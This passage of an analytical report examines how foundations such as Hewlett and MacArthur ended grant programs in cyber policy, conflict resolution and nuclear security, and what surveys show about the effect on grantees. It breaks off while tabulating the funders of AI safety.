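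The foundation's largest early grants were $15 million each to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, to train people who understood both technology and policy. Hewlett later gave think tanks larger and more flexible grants. Because its staff knew the money would stop, they also helped grantees learn to raise funds elsewhere.

Hewlett hired the consulting firm Informing Change to evaluate the results. The *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023) found a stronger field with more students and more experts. Many interviewees were confident that the university programs would survive, but the firm could not tell whether the think tanks had enough money to last. Hewlett had deliberately entered the field as nearly the only funder. Some interviewees suspected that its large early grants had discouraged other foundations by making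 further money look unnecessary.

The Hewlett Foundation's *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative* makes a more confident prediction, that what grantees had built "will persist and thrive" after the foundation's exit. The evaluation, which appeared before the last grants had run out, doesn't support that much confidence about the think tanks.

On July 16, 2026, less than three years after closing its Cyber Initiative, the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced a five-year Emerging Technology and Security Initiative that addresses many of the same issues. The foundation aims to provide $100 million through 2031 for work on artificial intelligence, biotechnology and quantum computing. One of the initiative's three priorities is to protect power grids, water systems and hospitals from attacks that use AI. Eli Sugarman, who used to direct the Cyber Initiative, is leading the new program in its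 startup phase. According to the announcement, it builds on the Cyber Initiative and on Hewlett's earlier work on nuclear security and conflict resolution.

The new program amounts to about $20 million a year, slightly more than the old one's average of $16 million, so Hewlett did not leave cyber policy for lack of interest in security. The end date gave grantees years to prepare but left a gap between the programs. A think tank that let its cyber researchers go in 2024 would have had to rebuild the team before it could compete for the new money. The first recipients Hewlett named were Stanford's Hoover Institution and Vanderbilt University's Institute of National Security. Neither was one of the Cyber Initiative's four "anchor" think tanks, although Stanford had received one of the original $15 million grants.

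### Hewlett under Amber Miller

Kramer's successor, Amber Miller, has started the technology program and begun reviewing older ones. Inside Philanthropy's *William and Flora Hewlett Foundation* (2026), a profile dated September 1, reports that Hewlett is refreshing its education strategy this year. The foundation is still working on schools but paying more attention to learning in libraries, museums, community organizations and workplaces. It is also reviewing its Gender Equity and Governance program, which made 278 grants worth $148.5 million in 2024, nearly a quarter of the $631 million Hewlett awarded that year.

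Neither review is a decision to end a program, and the profile doesn't report that Miller has ended either one. It advises organizations interested in the gender program to check that program's priorities before approaching Hewlett.

Hewlett's Racial Justice Initiative is due to end in 2031, when the foundation expects to fold important parts of it into other programs. The Fund for Shared Insight, a group of funders that encouraged foundations to listen to the people they serve, closed in 2026 after 12 years. Hewlett helped start the fund as part of the work on openness that followed the marketplace initiative. The profile doesn't connect either ending with Miller's arrival.

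### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could compare how often foundations end programs before and after a change of president. A simple count would not be enough, because a new president may prompt a review whose outcome depends on the evidence, which is close to Hewlett's own account of 2014. The table below uses hypothetical rates to show what each explanation would predict.

| Programs ended per year if the cause is... | Good results, ordinary year | Poor results, ordinary year | Good results, new president | Poor results, new president |
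|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence alone | 4% | 20% | 4% | 20% |
| The new president's interests | 4% | 4% | 20% | 20% |
| Evidence, but only when a new president orders a review | 4% | 4% | 4% | 20% |

The Nonprofit Marketplace Initiative belongs in the last column, where all three explanations predict the same rate, so studying that program more closely could not settle the argument between Schambra and Hewlett. Hewlett's research program had good results and survived a new president. This favors the evidence explanation only slightly, because 80 percent of such programs would survive even if the president's interests decided everything. BUILD also had good results but ended around a change of president, which at these rates is five times as likely if leadership is the cause.

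Researchers would need to record when a foundation decided to end a program and whether it had always planned to, because closing dates alone can mislead. Ford ended BUILD before Gerken took office, so a count based only on dates would treat it as an exit under the old president, even though Walker was making room for the new one. The same count would link the Cyber Initiative's closing to the end of Kramer's presidency, although Hewlett had set the date long before.

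They would also have to account for boards that pick a new president because they already want a new strategy. Presidents who die in office or retire at a fixed age would offer a fairer comparison, since the board did not choose when they left. The evaluations should date from before the new president arrived, because a new team can choose what to evaluate and which test to apply.

Researchers should track the grants each organization receives as well as the names of programs. When Ford turned 35 initiatives into 15 lines of work, some initiatives may have continued under new titles with the same grantees. A foundation can also keep a program's name and replace most of its grantees.

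## When the largest funder leaves a whole field

When GiveWell lost its Hewlett grant, it could turn to other donors. This is harder in a field with few funders, because the departing foundation's other grantees are asking the same funders for money. Grantees faced this problem when Hewlett left conflict resolution in 2004 and when MacArthur left nuclear security in 2023, but the conflict resolution groups had more ways to support themselves without foundations.

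### Hewlett and conflict resolution

Conflict resolution means using negotiation, mediation and diplomacy to help opposing sides reach agreement, whether in a divorce or a civil war. It was a young field when the Hewlett Foundation began funding it in 1984. Over the next 20 years Hewlett spent $160 million on it, in almost 900 grants to more than 320 organizations, according to the foundation's *Supporting the Study and Practice of Conflict Resolution*. Hewlett and several other large foundations helped build 18 university centers, the main practitioner organizations and the professional associations that connected them.

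This money gave Hewlett a say in how the field organized itself, as resource dependence theory predicts. In the late 1990s the foundation thought the field's associations were duplicating each other's work. Melamed, who co-founded a website for mediators, recalls in *The Mediate.com Story* that Hewlett committed $2.5 million to the field and proposed, as part of the package, that three of the associations merge. They became the Association for Conflict Resolution. Melamed reports that some people in the field find the merged group's mission too broad, "a mile wide and a foot deep".

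The Hewlett Foundation decided in October 2003 to end the program. In its 2004 annual report, it said that the field had matured and become largely self-sufficient, and that it wanted to spend the money on other social problems. It wasn't short of money at the time. The foundation expected to give away a record $254.3 million in 2003, over $30 million more than the year before (Hewlett Foundation, *Foundation to give away record $254.32 Million in 2003*, 2003). New awards fell to $169.5 million in 2004, but that October the board created a new program on global development.

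Hewlett did not accuse the grantees of failing. Terry Amsler, who directed the program, thought the research showed that conflict resolution had added "considerable and measurable value" to how society settles disputes. In *From the funder's perspective*, Amsler (2004) also acknowledged that there might be fewer good studies of its effects on whole systems. Program directors are likely to speak well of the work they funded, but Amsler's account fits the foundation's stated reasons for leaving.

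In its final year the program made $11.2 million in grants meant to strengthen the field before it left. Some of the largest went to associations as general operating support. The Association for Conflict Resolution received a three-year grant of $950,000 in the month Hewlett decided to leave, according to the Hewlett Foundation's grant record. The National Association for Community Mediation received a two-year grant of $750,000 in January 2004, and another $58,000 to write a business plan. The American Bar Association got $25,000 to plan fundraising for its dispute resolution section. The 2004 grants for business plans, fundraising and similar preparation came to at least $368,000, or about 3 percent of the year's total.

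Hewlett also tried to interest other foundations in conflict resolution as a tool for work they already funded. After leaving the field, it released guides for grantmakers on using conflict resolution in environmental disputes, community development and local governance. In May 2005 it published a history of the program, *Twenty Years of Field-Building*.

### What became of Hewlett's grantees

Nobody seems to have traced what happened to all 320 organizations. The survivors are the easiest to find, so any partial list will make the exit look less harmful than it was.

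The main associations survived. Melamed writes that the Association for Conflict Resolution has been celebrating its 25th anniversary, and the National Association for Community Mediation was still active in 2020, when its president appeared on a JAMS podcast. A small network of international practitioners received a $1 million planning grant from Hewlett in 2003 and became the Alliance for Peacebuilding in 2006, according to JLI. It now has nearly 300 member organizations, according to *Alliance for Peacebuilding*, the Carnegie Corporation's record of a new grant in September 2026.

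Some of the university centers had their universities to fall back on. The CUNY Dispute Resolution Consortium's *DRC Hewlett Theory Center Conference Proceedings* lists George Mason University's institute among the "theory centers" that Hewlett supported. The institute later became a full school of the university and added an undergraduate degree, which brings in tuition.

Some replacement funding came from the mediation business. JAMS, the largest private provider of mediation and arbitration, set up a foundation in 2002, funded by the company and its mediators. By 2020 it had given about $10 million, or less than $600,000 a year. The American Arbitration Association and its panel members support a similar foundation, which has given more than $12 million over the past decade, according to the AAA-ICDR Foundation (2026). Together, the two foundations have given about $1.8 million a year,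 less than a quarter of Hewlett's average of $8 million, even before adjusting for inflation.

The JAMS Foundation's *Celebrating 20 Years* describes the foundation as the largest private funder of dispute resolution throughout its first two decades. That can't be right for the first few years, since Hewlett gave about as much in 2004 alone as the JAMS Foundation did in its first 18 years. But if the description is roughly true for later years, no other foundation took over Hewlett's role in the domestic part of the field. The associations survived with much less philanthropic money.

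Some of the international groups relied heavily on government funding, which was also risky. Search for Common Ground, a Hewlett grantee in 2004, says in *From Crisis to Catalyst* that it lost $23 million in American government funding at once. In *A Letter from AfP's Executive Director*, Liz Hume of the Alliance for Peacebuilding described the 2025 cuts as devastating to peacebuilding worldwide.

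These later losses make it hard to judge Hewlett's exit by counting closures. The Meridian Institute, which employed conflict resolution specialists, announced that it was closing after 28 years, and its leaders cited current threats to American nonprofits. It had received $15,000 from Hewlett's conflict resolution program in 2003, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Meridian Institute*, and later got Hewlett money for work on farm policy. A count of closed former grantees would include Meridian, but the 2004 exit almost certainly had nothing to do with its closure.

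### MacArthur's nuclear deadline

MacArthur began its program on international peace and security in 1984, the same year Hewlett began funding conflict resolution. MacArthur gave $460 million over three decades to strengthen nuclear security, according to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*. The money went to think tanks, university centers and campaign groups that study nuclear weapons, advise officials and arrange unofficial talks between rival countries.

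Julia Stasch, who became MacArthur's president in 2014, wanted the foundation to do fewer things on a larger scale. She replaced many of its 18 programs with a few "Big Bets", each of which aimed for a major change within a limited time. Nuclear security became one of them, and MacArthur spent $100 million on it between 2015 and 2020. The goal was to eliminate stockpiles of weapons-usable uranium and plutonium. As steps toward this, MacArthur aimed for a stronger and more stable system of nuclear treaties and institutions by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030.

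A 2020 review for MacArthur by the consultancy ORS Impact found that grantees had developed credible policy ideas, contributed to small reductions in nuclear material and helped keep governments talking to one another, but that neither the grants nor the political situation offered a "line-of-sight" to the program's two goals. In February 2021 MacArthur emailed its grantees that the program would end. John Tierney, who runs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, said he didn't think anyone he knew in the field had expected it, according to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* (2024).

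MacArthur had also changed presidents, with John Palfrey replacing Stasch in 2019. Emma Belcher, who had led the nuclear program for nearly a decade, left in 2020 to run the Ploughshares Fund, another nuclear funder. Palfrey, who hadn't chosen the program, therefore received the review at about the time the program's main advocate on the staff left. As with Hewlett's marketplace initiative, either the disappointing review or the new president could explain the exit.

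### The final $30 million

MacArthur gave its grantees about three years' notice and set aside $30 million for a last phase, called the capstone. Three of its staff, Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, wrote that the foundation also provided transitional funding for work under the old strategy. One grantee used its multiyear operating grant to secure matching funds from an individual donor. Another proposed to put its final award into an endowment to fund a nuclear policy fellowship permanently.

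MacArthur commissioned an evaluation of the capstone and published it as *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). The evaluators held 62 interviews with 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024. Of these interviews, 32 were with grantees and 30 were with outsiders such as nuclear experts and other funders. The evaluators also read grant reports and publications and counted the grantees' events and written work. They rated progress on each of the capstone's four parts on a scale of none, some, mixed and good.

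| Part of the capstone | Aim | Grants | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivate | Bring new people and organizations into the field | $5.5 million to 13 grantees | Mixed progress |
| Innovate | Challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence | $4.3 million to 5 grantees | Some progress |
| Lead | Reduce the security risks of expanding nuclear power | $3.1 million to 5 grantees | Some progress |
| Preserve | Give core organizations flexible support | $12.8 million to 10 grantees | Good progress |

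Only Preserve was mainly for keeping existing organizations going. It received half the money in the table and reached 10 organizations, while the nuclear program had supported 94 since 2015.

The evaluators rated Preserve highest, but its financial results were modest. All 10 organizations had tried to raise money, and nearly half had found replacement funding, which could be anything from a small donation to the full amount of the old grant. Most of the 10, including some that had found new money, doubted that they could keep working as before. Most were anxious but hopeful, a couple were confident, and a couple felt that their organization or the field was in crisis.

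"Good progress" therefore meant that the grantees were trying to solve the problem, and some had partly succeeded. The interviews ended about seven months after the last year of grantmaking, when some organizations may still have been spending their final grants. The evaluators could record how leaders expected to cope, but it was too early to know whether they would.

The exit also seems to have worked against Cultivate, MacArthur's effort to diversify the field. A few grantees observed that women and people of color who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. MacArthur had helped recruit people while removing much of the money that might have paid them. The grantees' accounts are anecdotal but plausible, since new staff often hold the least secure jobs.

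Established organizations had very different prospects. Tierney told Inside Philanthropy that his center was "very stable" and would adjust. Rachel Bronson, who ran the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was grateful for the three years' notice but said the exit was already "proving disruptive". Her organization was among those that received Preserve money.

### Why estimates of the gap differ

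MacArthur estimated that it supplied about 45 percent of philanthropic funding for civil society groups working on nuclear issues, mainly in the United States. But in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022), Alexandra Toma, who had led an association of peace and security funders, expected a gap of only about $5 million a year after 2023, or 11 percent of what she estimated private philanthropy spent on nuclear issues.

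MacArthur's figure is its share of the funding before it left, while Toma's is the shortfall that remains after a new funder arrives. She estimated that MacArthur had given about $15 million a year between 2014 and 2020, then subtracted the $10 million a year that Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on catastrophic risks, expected to give.

Even before that subtraction, MacArthur's share is only 32 percent by Toma's figures. The table shows two ways to get closer to 45 percent.

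| Calculation | MacArthur's grants per year | All private nuclear funding per year | MacArthur's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toma's figures | $15 million | $47 million | 32% |
| A higher figure for MacArthur's grants | $20 million | $47 million | 43% |
| A narrower definition of the field | $15 million | $33 million (implied) | 45% |

The $20 million figure comes from Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. It is probably a little high, since $100 million over the six years from 2015 to 2020 is about $17 million a year. MacArthur may also have used a narrower definition, since it counted money for civil society groups, mostly American ones, while Toma counted private funding for nuclear issues in general. Either difference could explain most of the disagreement, and both may have played a part.

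For a grantee, who gets the new money matters more than the total. A think tank that received 40 percent of its budget from MacArthur would still lose that 40 percent if Longview funded other organizations, even though the field as a whole loses only 11 percent. Toma warned that the totals were misleading because MacArthur had supported several organizations with few other major funders. She predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain" despite her small estimate of the gap.

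Toma was writing to persuade new funders to enter the field, so she had a reason to stress the danger. But she also criticized funders that keep a weak grantee on "philanthropic life-support" for years with too little money to do its work well, and suggested that some groups take the opportunity to merge or close. Two campaign groups, Global Zero and Beyond the Bomb, were about to merge in 2022, before MacArthur's money had run out.

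Her $5 million estimate also depended on Longview giving as much as it planned and the other funders staying. The MacArthur evaluators found in 2024 that the field had fewer resources after the exit, but they did not quantify the loss. Nobody seems to have published totals for the field's funding or staff in 2025 or 2026, so it isn't clear whether the brain drain happened. The grants database that Toma used could eventually show how much money the field lost. Measuring the brain drain would require tracking the people who worked in the field, as Tham and colleagues did with laboratory staff.

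### Who else could pay

Conflict resolution had paying customers. People in a dispute pay mediators because settling is often cheaper than going to court. Courts also send cases to mediation, and state governments use it too. Hewlett's last grantees included Maryland's mediation office and the Montana Consensus Council, which helped groups agree on public policy. Universities could charge students to learn the skills, and professional associations could collect dues from practitioners.

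This income doesn't cover everything Hewlett had paid for. A company that hires a mediator isn't trying to fund work on conflict theory or free mediation for poor neighborhoods. But the people who earned fees had an interest in keeping the field alive, and the two industry foundations show that some were willing to pay for it.

Nuclear security groups have little to sell, because if a think tank helps prevent a nuclear war, everyone benefits whether or not they paid for its work. Economists call this a public good, and governments usually pay for public goods because private buyers won't. But many of these groups exist to question what governments do with nuclear weapons, which would be harder if they relied on government money. Toma argued that philanthropy was needed as a check on governments. She compared the $42 million a year she expected philanthropy to spend after MacArthur's exit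 with the $63.4 billion that the US government was spending.

Universities offer the field some protection, since it includes centers at Harvard and Stanford. Individual donors may also help, and Bronson reported rapidly growing interest from readers under 35. But the main alternative to MacArthur was other foundations. Carnegie Corporation and the Ploughshares Fund remained, and the Skoll Foundation told Inside Philanthropy in 2024 that it had no plans to change its nuclear work. Belcher said MacArthur's exit was a reminder of how few funders the field had.

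MacArthur gave longer notice than Hewlett and spent more on its final phase, but preparation helps grantees find money only if somebody is willing to provide it. In India, the government was ready to take over the Avahan projects. The conflict resolution groups had clients, courts and universities, though many of the groups had to manage with less money. MacArthur's grantees mostly had to interest philanthropists in a problem that few of them were funding.

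### Does a missed deadline mean the work failed?

Hewlett left a field it considered a success, while MacArthur left one where its goals seemed out of reach. The grantees could have done equally good work in both cases.

MacArthur's goals depended on governments, which its grantees could advise but not control. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told Inside Philanthropy that experts had been trying to end the production of weapons-usable material and eliminate stockpiles since the 1960s. He thought it could be unrealistic to expect a transformation in five to ten years. If he was right, MacArthur would probably have missed its deadlines even with excellent grantees, so the missed deadlines are weak evidence of how good the grantees were.

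Tierney pointed instead to the fall in the number of nuclear weapons, from over 70,000 to under 15,000. This is good evidence that arms control can work, but weaker evidence for MacArthur's Big Bet, because the total had already fallen to nearly 16,000 by 2015, when the program began.

Michael Krepon, an arms control expert whose work MacArthur had supported, wanted to judge the field by the disasters that did not happen. In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, he argued that every annual bet MacArthur had placed on preventing nuclear war had succeeded. He thought the foundation had set an unnecessary extra test, then left the field when the problem predictably persisted.

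Krepon is right that prevention counts as an achievement, but a year without nuclear war is very weak evidence that the grants prevented one. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is 1 percent a year without the grants and 0.9 percent with them. The chance of avoiding one for 30 years is then 74 percent without the grants and 76 percent with them, so even 30 years without a nuclear war can't show whether the money helped.

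The same hypothetical numbers also give a foundation a reason to keep paying. If a nuclear war would kill 100 million people, lowering the yearly risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save 100,000 lives a year on average. At $15 million a year, that would cost $150 per life. Nobody knows whether MacArthur's grants had an effect near that size. But a program could be worth far more than it costs even if no evaluation could detect its effect.

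A funder in this position can't rely on final outcomes, so it has to look at intermediate ones, such as whether officials used a grantee's proposal or whether unofficial talks led to formal ones. ORS Impact found such results. Its review gave MacArthur a good reason to drop its two goals, but a weaker reason to stop funding nuclear work altogether. The foundation could have kept the grantees and set a more modest goal.

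Palfrey gave a more general reason for ending programs, telling Inside Philanthropy that a foundation that never did so could not "change with the times" or support a more diverse set of grantees. That is the usual argument for resets, but it depends on the new work being more valuable than the old, and the nuclear review was not designed to test that.

The old work may also have become more valuable after MacArthur decided to leave. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a year after the email to grantees, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. MacArthur had planned to commit all the capstone money by the middle of that year, and it kept to its timetable. Tierney's center stayed in touch in case the foundation changed its mind. In 2024 Palfrey said he was confident that MacArthur would still be involved in peace and security after 2026, though with a different strategy.

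## What surveys and interviews show about foundation exits

Hewlett's and MacArthur's exits each show how one field coped. Other researchers have looked for wider patterns by asking foundation staff and grantees about exits they went through. The answers help explain how exits go wrong, but they don't reliably show how often that happens or how many grantees close.

### Foundations and grantees remember exits differently

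In 2018 the Johnson Center for Philanthropy emailed a survey to 134 foundations and 273 nonprofits that were members of Independent Sector, an American association of both. Seventeen foundations and 26 nonprofits completed it. Fifteen of these foundations had ended a funding relationship, and 18 of these nonprofits had lost money because a foundation closed or changed strategy. The researchers also interviewed staff at four of the foundations and two of the nonprofits.

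Foundations most often said they had given two or three years' notice of their exit, while nonprofits were more likely to report a year or less. Both nonprofits interviewed had less than three months' notice. The foundations had usually known for much longer, since on average they made their last grant four years after deciding to leave.

| Share agreeing | Foundations | Nonprofits |
|---|---|---|
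| The foundation helped grantees strengthen their organizations | 64% | 6% |
| The grant agreement mentioned the exit | 53% | 6% |
| The foundation had a well-developed exit plan | 100% | 39% |
| Grantees depended on the foundation | 71% | 33% |
| The foundation was open about the exit process | 47% | 72% |

The nonprofits judged the foundations more favorably than the foundations judged themselves only on openness. Seven of the eight foundations that answered a question about their exit plans said grantees had contributed to them, but none of the nonprofits recalled contributing to one. The interviews suggest why, since the only conversations with grantees that the four foundations described were the ones in which they told them about the exit.

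Nearly 80 percent of the nonprofits said the exit had hurt their work. More than 60 percent cut or ended programs, and another 20 percent made other changes, such as reducing staff. Yet only a third had considered themselves dependent on the foundation, and nearly half of all the nonprofits surveyed received more than ten foundation grants a year. One of the two nonprofits interviewed had received steady funding for eight or nine years and expected more. When the funding ended, the nonprofit had to change its staffing and programs and start emergency fundraising. Its representative said the consequences "probably actually cost us more than we actually received". The other, a larger organization, reported no harm.

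These percentages describe the respondents and can't be generalized to all nonprofits. With only 18 nonprofits, chance alone could put the true share harmed anywhere from about 55 to 91 percent. That range assumes a random sample, but fewer than one in ten of the invited nonprofits completed the survey. If harmed nonprofits were three times as likely to answer as unharmed ones, the true share would be about 54 percent. But the survey could hardly have recorded closures, the worst outcome, because nonprofits that had closed would probably have dropped off the membership list.

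The researchers also couldn't match foundations with their own grantees, so the table's two columns describe different exits. They acknowledge that foundations may have been more willing to take part if they had thought hard about exits, and nonprofits if they had a grievance. That could produce most of the gaps in the table even if everyone remembered accurately.

### Funders' views of ocean conservation

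Le Cornu, Gruby and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptualizing responsible exits in conservation philanthropy*, describe their work as the first empirical study of exit processes in ocean conservation philanthropy. In 2019 and 2020 they interviewed 47 people, mostly program officers, who had worked with 36 foundations, including 10 of the 20 largest private funders of marine work. In 2021 they discussed the results at a workshop with 41 people, 32 of whom they had already interviewed.

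The researchers divided exits into three types. A foundation plans an embedded exit from the start, as when a program has a fixed end date. An organic exit arises along the way, for example because the board changes its priorities. A forced exit follows something outside the foundation's control, such as a market crash. Most strategy resets would count as organic exits. Some people who had run embedded exits told the researchers they had little experience with exits. They didn't count a scheduled ending as one, even though their grantees had still lost the money.

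Le Cornu and colleagues report funders' opinions about when an exit harms a field, but no measurements. Interviewees thought sudden exits did the most damage to organizations that were already struggling. They also feared several foundations leaving around the same time, and some worried that their own departure would put an unwanted burden on the funders who stayed. At the workshop, several people asked why foundations had to leave at all. The study includes no grantees, so it can't show whether those who lost funding saw the dangers the same way.

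### Packard's grantees in Fiji and Palau

*Responsible Exits and Social Outcomes of Conservation Philanthropy* (Le Cornu, 2025), a later study by one of the same researchers, did ask them. It examines the Packard Foundation's departure from Fiji and Palau, two Pacific island countries where it had spent about $20 million on marine conservation. Packard's exit was among the closest to what the guides for foundations recommend. The foundation approved a final phase in 2013 and planned to leave by 2020. It reduced its grants gradually, paid for training, and introduced grantees to other funders.

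In 2018 and 2019, the research team held 50 interviews that covered the exit, with 68 people in all. Most were grantees, and the rest were mainly government staff, consultants and other donors. More than a third of the interviews were mostly pessimistic, just under a third were mixed, just over a quarter were optimistic, and the remaining few were largely indifferent.

The optimists often credited Packard's long notice, final grants and help with fundraising. The pessimists had some complaints about Packard, including that it had divided the final grants unequally, but much of what worried them was beyond its control. They saw few other funders in the region, and MacArthur was leaving at about the same time. They also expected new funders to be less flexible and to prefer short projects. Even people who felt confident about their own organizations feared for small local groups, which often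 lacked the staff to apply for large government grants.

Le Cornu found no major difference between views in the two countries, even though Palau should have had an advantage because it charges tourists a fee that pays for protected marine areas. One possible explanation is that public money doesn't reach everyone, since some interviewees said that only certain organizations could get it. There were also too few interviews to detect a modest difference.

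Packard helped pay for this research, which might have made grantees reluctant to criticize Packard. That makes the amount of pessimism they expressed about the future more believable, but the interviews took place before the last grants ended, so they can't show which organizations later ran short of money.

### When the funder has led the field

Barbara Kibbe interviewed 19 people for *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* while working at the S. D. Bechtel, Jr. Foundation, which was preparing to close. The foundation staff, grantees, intermediaries and consultants she interviewed described more than a dozen exits. Exits were hardest when a foundation had led the work itself, given much more than anyone else, or left sooner than grantees expected. One funder said its central position had made it harder to attract other funders. Some people suspected that Hewlett's early grants for cyber policy had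 the same effect.

In one of Kibbe's cases, a foundation's staff believed an initiative would run for ten years, but the board had committed to only five and declined to renew it. An executive at the foundation reported that two of the ten grantees had been able to continue the work as planned. This is the closest any of these studies comes to a survival rate, but it is one person's account of one exit, and grantees that dropped the work may have stayed open.

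*Exiting From Large-Scale Initiatives* (Cao Yu, Jhawar and Berman, 2017) draws on interviews with 30 leaders from 17 foundations. The California Endowment commissioned the research to help it plan the end of its ten-year program, Building Healthy Communities. The researchers concluded that a foundation can leave without undermining what its program achieved, and that its grantees can come out stronger. But they interviewed no grantees, and only a handful of the leaders had completed such an exit.

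The leaders, who knew more about what happens inside a foundation, said that some program officers leave once they see where the new strategy is heading, and that those who remain have to plan the exit on top of their usual work. Grantees then have to deal with unfamiliar people just as they are losing the foundation's support. More than half the nonprofits in the Johnson Center's survey reported a change of program staff during the exit, and many said the change led to inconsistent messages.

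### What the guides recommend

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation paid for one of the earlier guides, *Exiting Responsibly* (2011). Kibbe quotes its finding that it is "disconcertingly common" for foundations to leave fields with little notice and unclear reasons. One of the newest comes from staff at three other foundations. Bell, Teleki and Vazquez (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, used earlier research, focus groups, interviews with foundation staff and nonprofit leaders, and their own experience. They summarize its seven elements in *When Shift Happens, What Does It Mean for Philanthropy to Leave Well?* (2026):

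1. On entering a field, tell grantees what would lead the foundation to leave.
2. Write an exit plan with a timeline, and be willing to adjust it.
3. Communicate clearly and often, and listen to the replies.
4. Build fair relationships with grantees well before the exit.
5. Help grantees prepare to last without the foundation, and reduce funding over at least a year.
6. Make sure the foundation has the staff and systems to manage the exit.
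7. Record the lessons and share them.

Nobody in these studies argues against early notice, but the right moment is hard to choose. Bell and colleagues warn that telling grantees too early can cause needless stress, while a grantee whom Kibbe interviewed wanted to know while the foundation was still deciding. A Mott Foundation representative advised, in an interview with Cao Yu and colleagues, answering "yes", "no" or "we don't know", and never "maybe". A foundation can follow this sensible rule by announcing a strategy review without hinting at the result.

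The guides also recommend that foundations be honest about why they are leaving. In *Heading for the Exit?*, Bissell, Jarvis and Christel (2021) collected lessons from a group of foundations that support transparency in government. They advise a foundation that leaves for internal reasons to tell other funders that the grantees' performance wasn't the cause. Otherwise those funders may start to doubt the grantees and leave as well.

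MacArthur's experience shows how difficult it is to explain an exit to grantees. When it left Mexico, its staff met or called 80 organizations before announcing the exit publicly. They also asked other funders to mention the coming exit openly so that grantees would believe it. Bissell, who used to run MacArthur's Mexico office, and her co-authors say that grantees can misunderstand the reasons for an exit even after frequent and clear explanations. According to Le Cornu, Julia Stasch, MacArthur's president during its turn to Big Bets, wrote in 2017 that she regretted the "confusion among grantees" about how the foundation had chosen which areas to leave.

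Help in finding other funders seems to work best when it is direct. Several funders told Kibbe that paying for fundraising consultants near the end had produced poor results, and one had done better by recruiting new donors itself. Two foundations interviewed by the Johnson Center had also tried to connect grantees with other funders, but both found this hard and did not always succeed. A grantee can also lose matching funds if it was using the departing foundation's money to qualify for them. Bissell and colleagues suggest that funders who require a match allow a grace period.

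### Sorting grantees by how hard the exit will hit them

Many foundations make tie-off grants, but giving every grantee the same amount can waste money. Suppose a foundation has been giving two grantees $200,000 a year each and has $400,000 left for final grants. One grantee has an annual budget of $400,000 and the other $4 million. An equal split would extend each grantee's funding by a year. The larger one is losing only 5 percent of its budget and could probably adjust without help, while the smaller one is losing half. Giving the smaller grantee the whole sum would extend its funding by two years.

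The Skillman Foundation in Detroit did something similar, though less extreme. Laila Bell, a Skillman vice president who co-wrote *When Shift Happens*, described the process in an interview with Grantmakers In Health, an association of health funders. Skillman first estimated how the exit would affect its grantees' finances, based on their budget size and other characteristics. It then reduced its funding over three years and gave more to the organizations it expected to suffer most, such as small neighborhood groups and groups led by people of color.

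Skillman also gave grantees separate money for needs such as planning, communications and fundraising. Bell said nonprofits often spend everything they have on the people they serve and neglect their own organizations, even during an exit. One funder in the transparency group surveyed its grantees' finances and told other funders which grantees were in the most danger.

This approach has a drawback the guides don't discuss, which is that it gives less to grantees that worked hard to find other funders, and grantees that expect this have less reason to look. It also conflicts with a foundation's wish to protect its best results. One leader told Cao Yu and colleagues that the communities with the most resources often carry out a foundation's program most successfully. After its ten-year commitment to one program ended, MacArthur continued to fund half the communities in it, choosing those that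 had made headway. A foundation with limited money for final grants may have to choose between its strongest grantees and its most vulnerable ones.

### Whether a careful exit helps grantees survive

Foundations paid for or wrote nearly all of this research. The Bechtel foundation commissioned the Johnson Center's survey and employed Kibbe. Packard and another conservation funder paid for the ocean studies. The funders may sincerely want to improve, but they decide which questions to ask and often whom to interview.

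Grantees also have reasons to be polite. One foundation employee told the Johnson Center that nonprofits don't give honest feedback because they fear for their future funding. Jaime Vazquez, another co-author of *When Shift Happens*, had worked for the Omidyar Network. Vazquez told Grantmakers In Health about a grantee who knew this and placed Omidyar's exit in the top quarter of those it had experienced.

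Foundations rarely evaluate the effects of their exits. Only one of the exits Kibbe studied led to an evaluation, and the foundation didn't share the report externally. Four years later, Bissell and colleagues hadn't seen any funder return to assess the effect one, two or five years after leaving a field. Vazquez said in 2026 that philanthropy still rarely measures the longer-term results. Skillman has hired outside evaluators to examine its exit, including how grantees experienced it.

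The best practices for foundation exits are plausible, but almost nobody has tested whether they help grantees survive. The closest thing to a test is the Avahan handover, where the better-prepared rounds went more smoothly, though conditions were unusually favorable.

Testing whether careful exits help grantees survive would require many more grantees. American foundations list their grants on public tax returns, which researchers could use to identify organizations that lost funding in strategy resets. They could then ask the foundations how much notice and final support they gave, and check which organizations were still operating five years later. If 15 percent closed after abrupt exits and 10 percent after careful ones, researchers would need about 680 organizations in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to compare organizations of similar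 size and financial health, because foundations that leave carefully may have chosen stronger grantees.

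## AI safety's main funder and the Good Ventures exits of 2024

At most of the foundations in these surveys, trustees or staff managed money left by a founder. AI safety's largest funder still answers to two living donors, who can reject its staff's recommendations.

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Good Ventures gets most of its research and advice from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, has operated independently since 2017, and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Tuna chairs it and Alexander Berger is its chief executive. The organization began funding AI safety in 2015, when few other philanthropists took the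 subject seriously.

### How concentrated the money is

The table adds up public figures and estimates, as they stood in mid-2026, for eleven funders of AI safety.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
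| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
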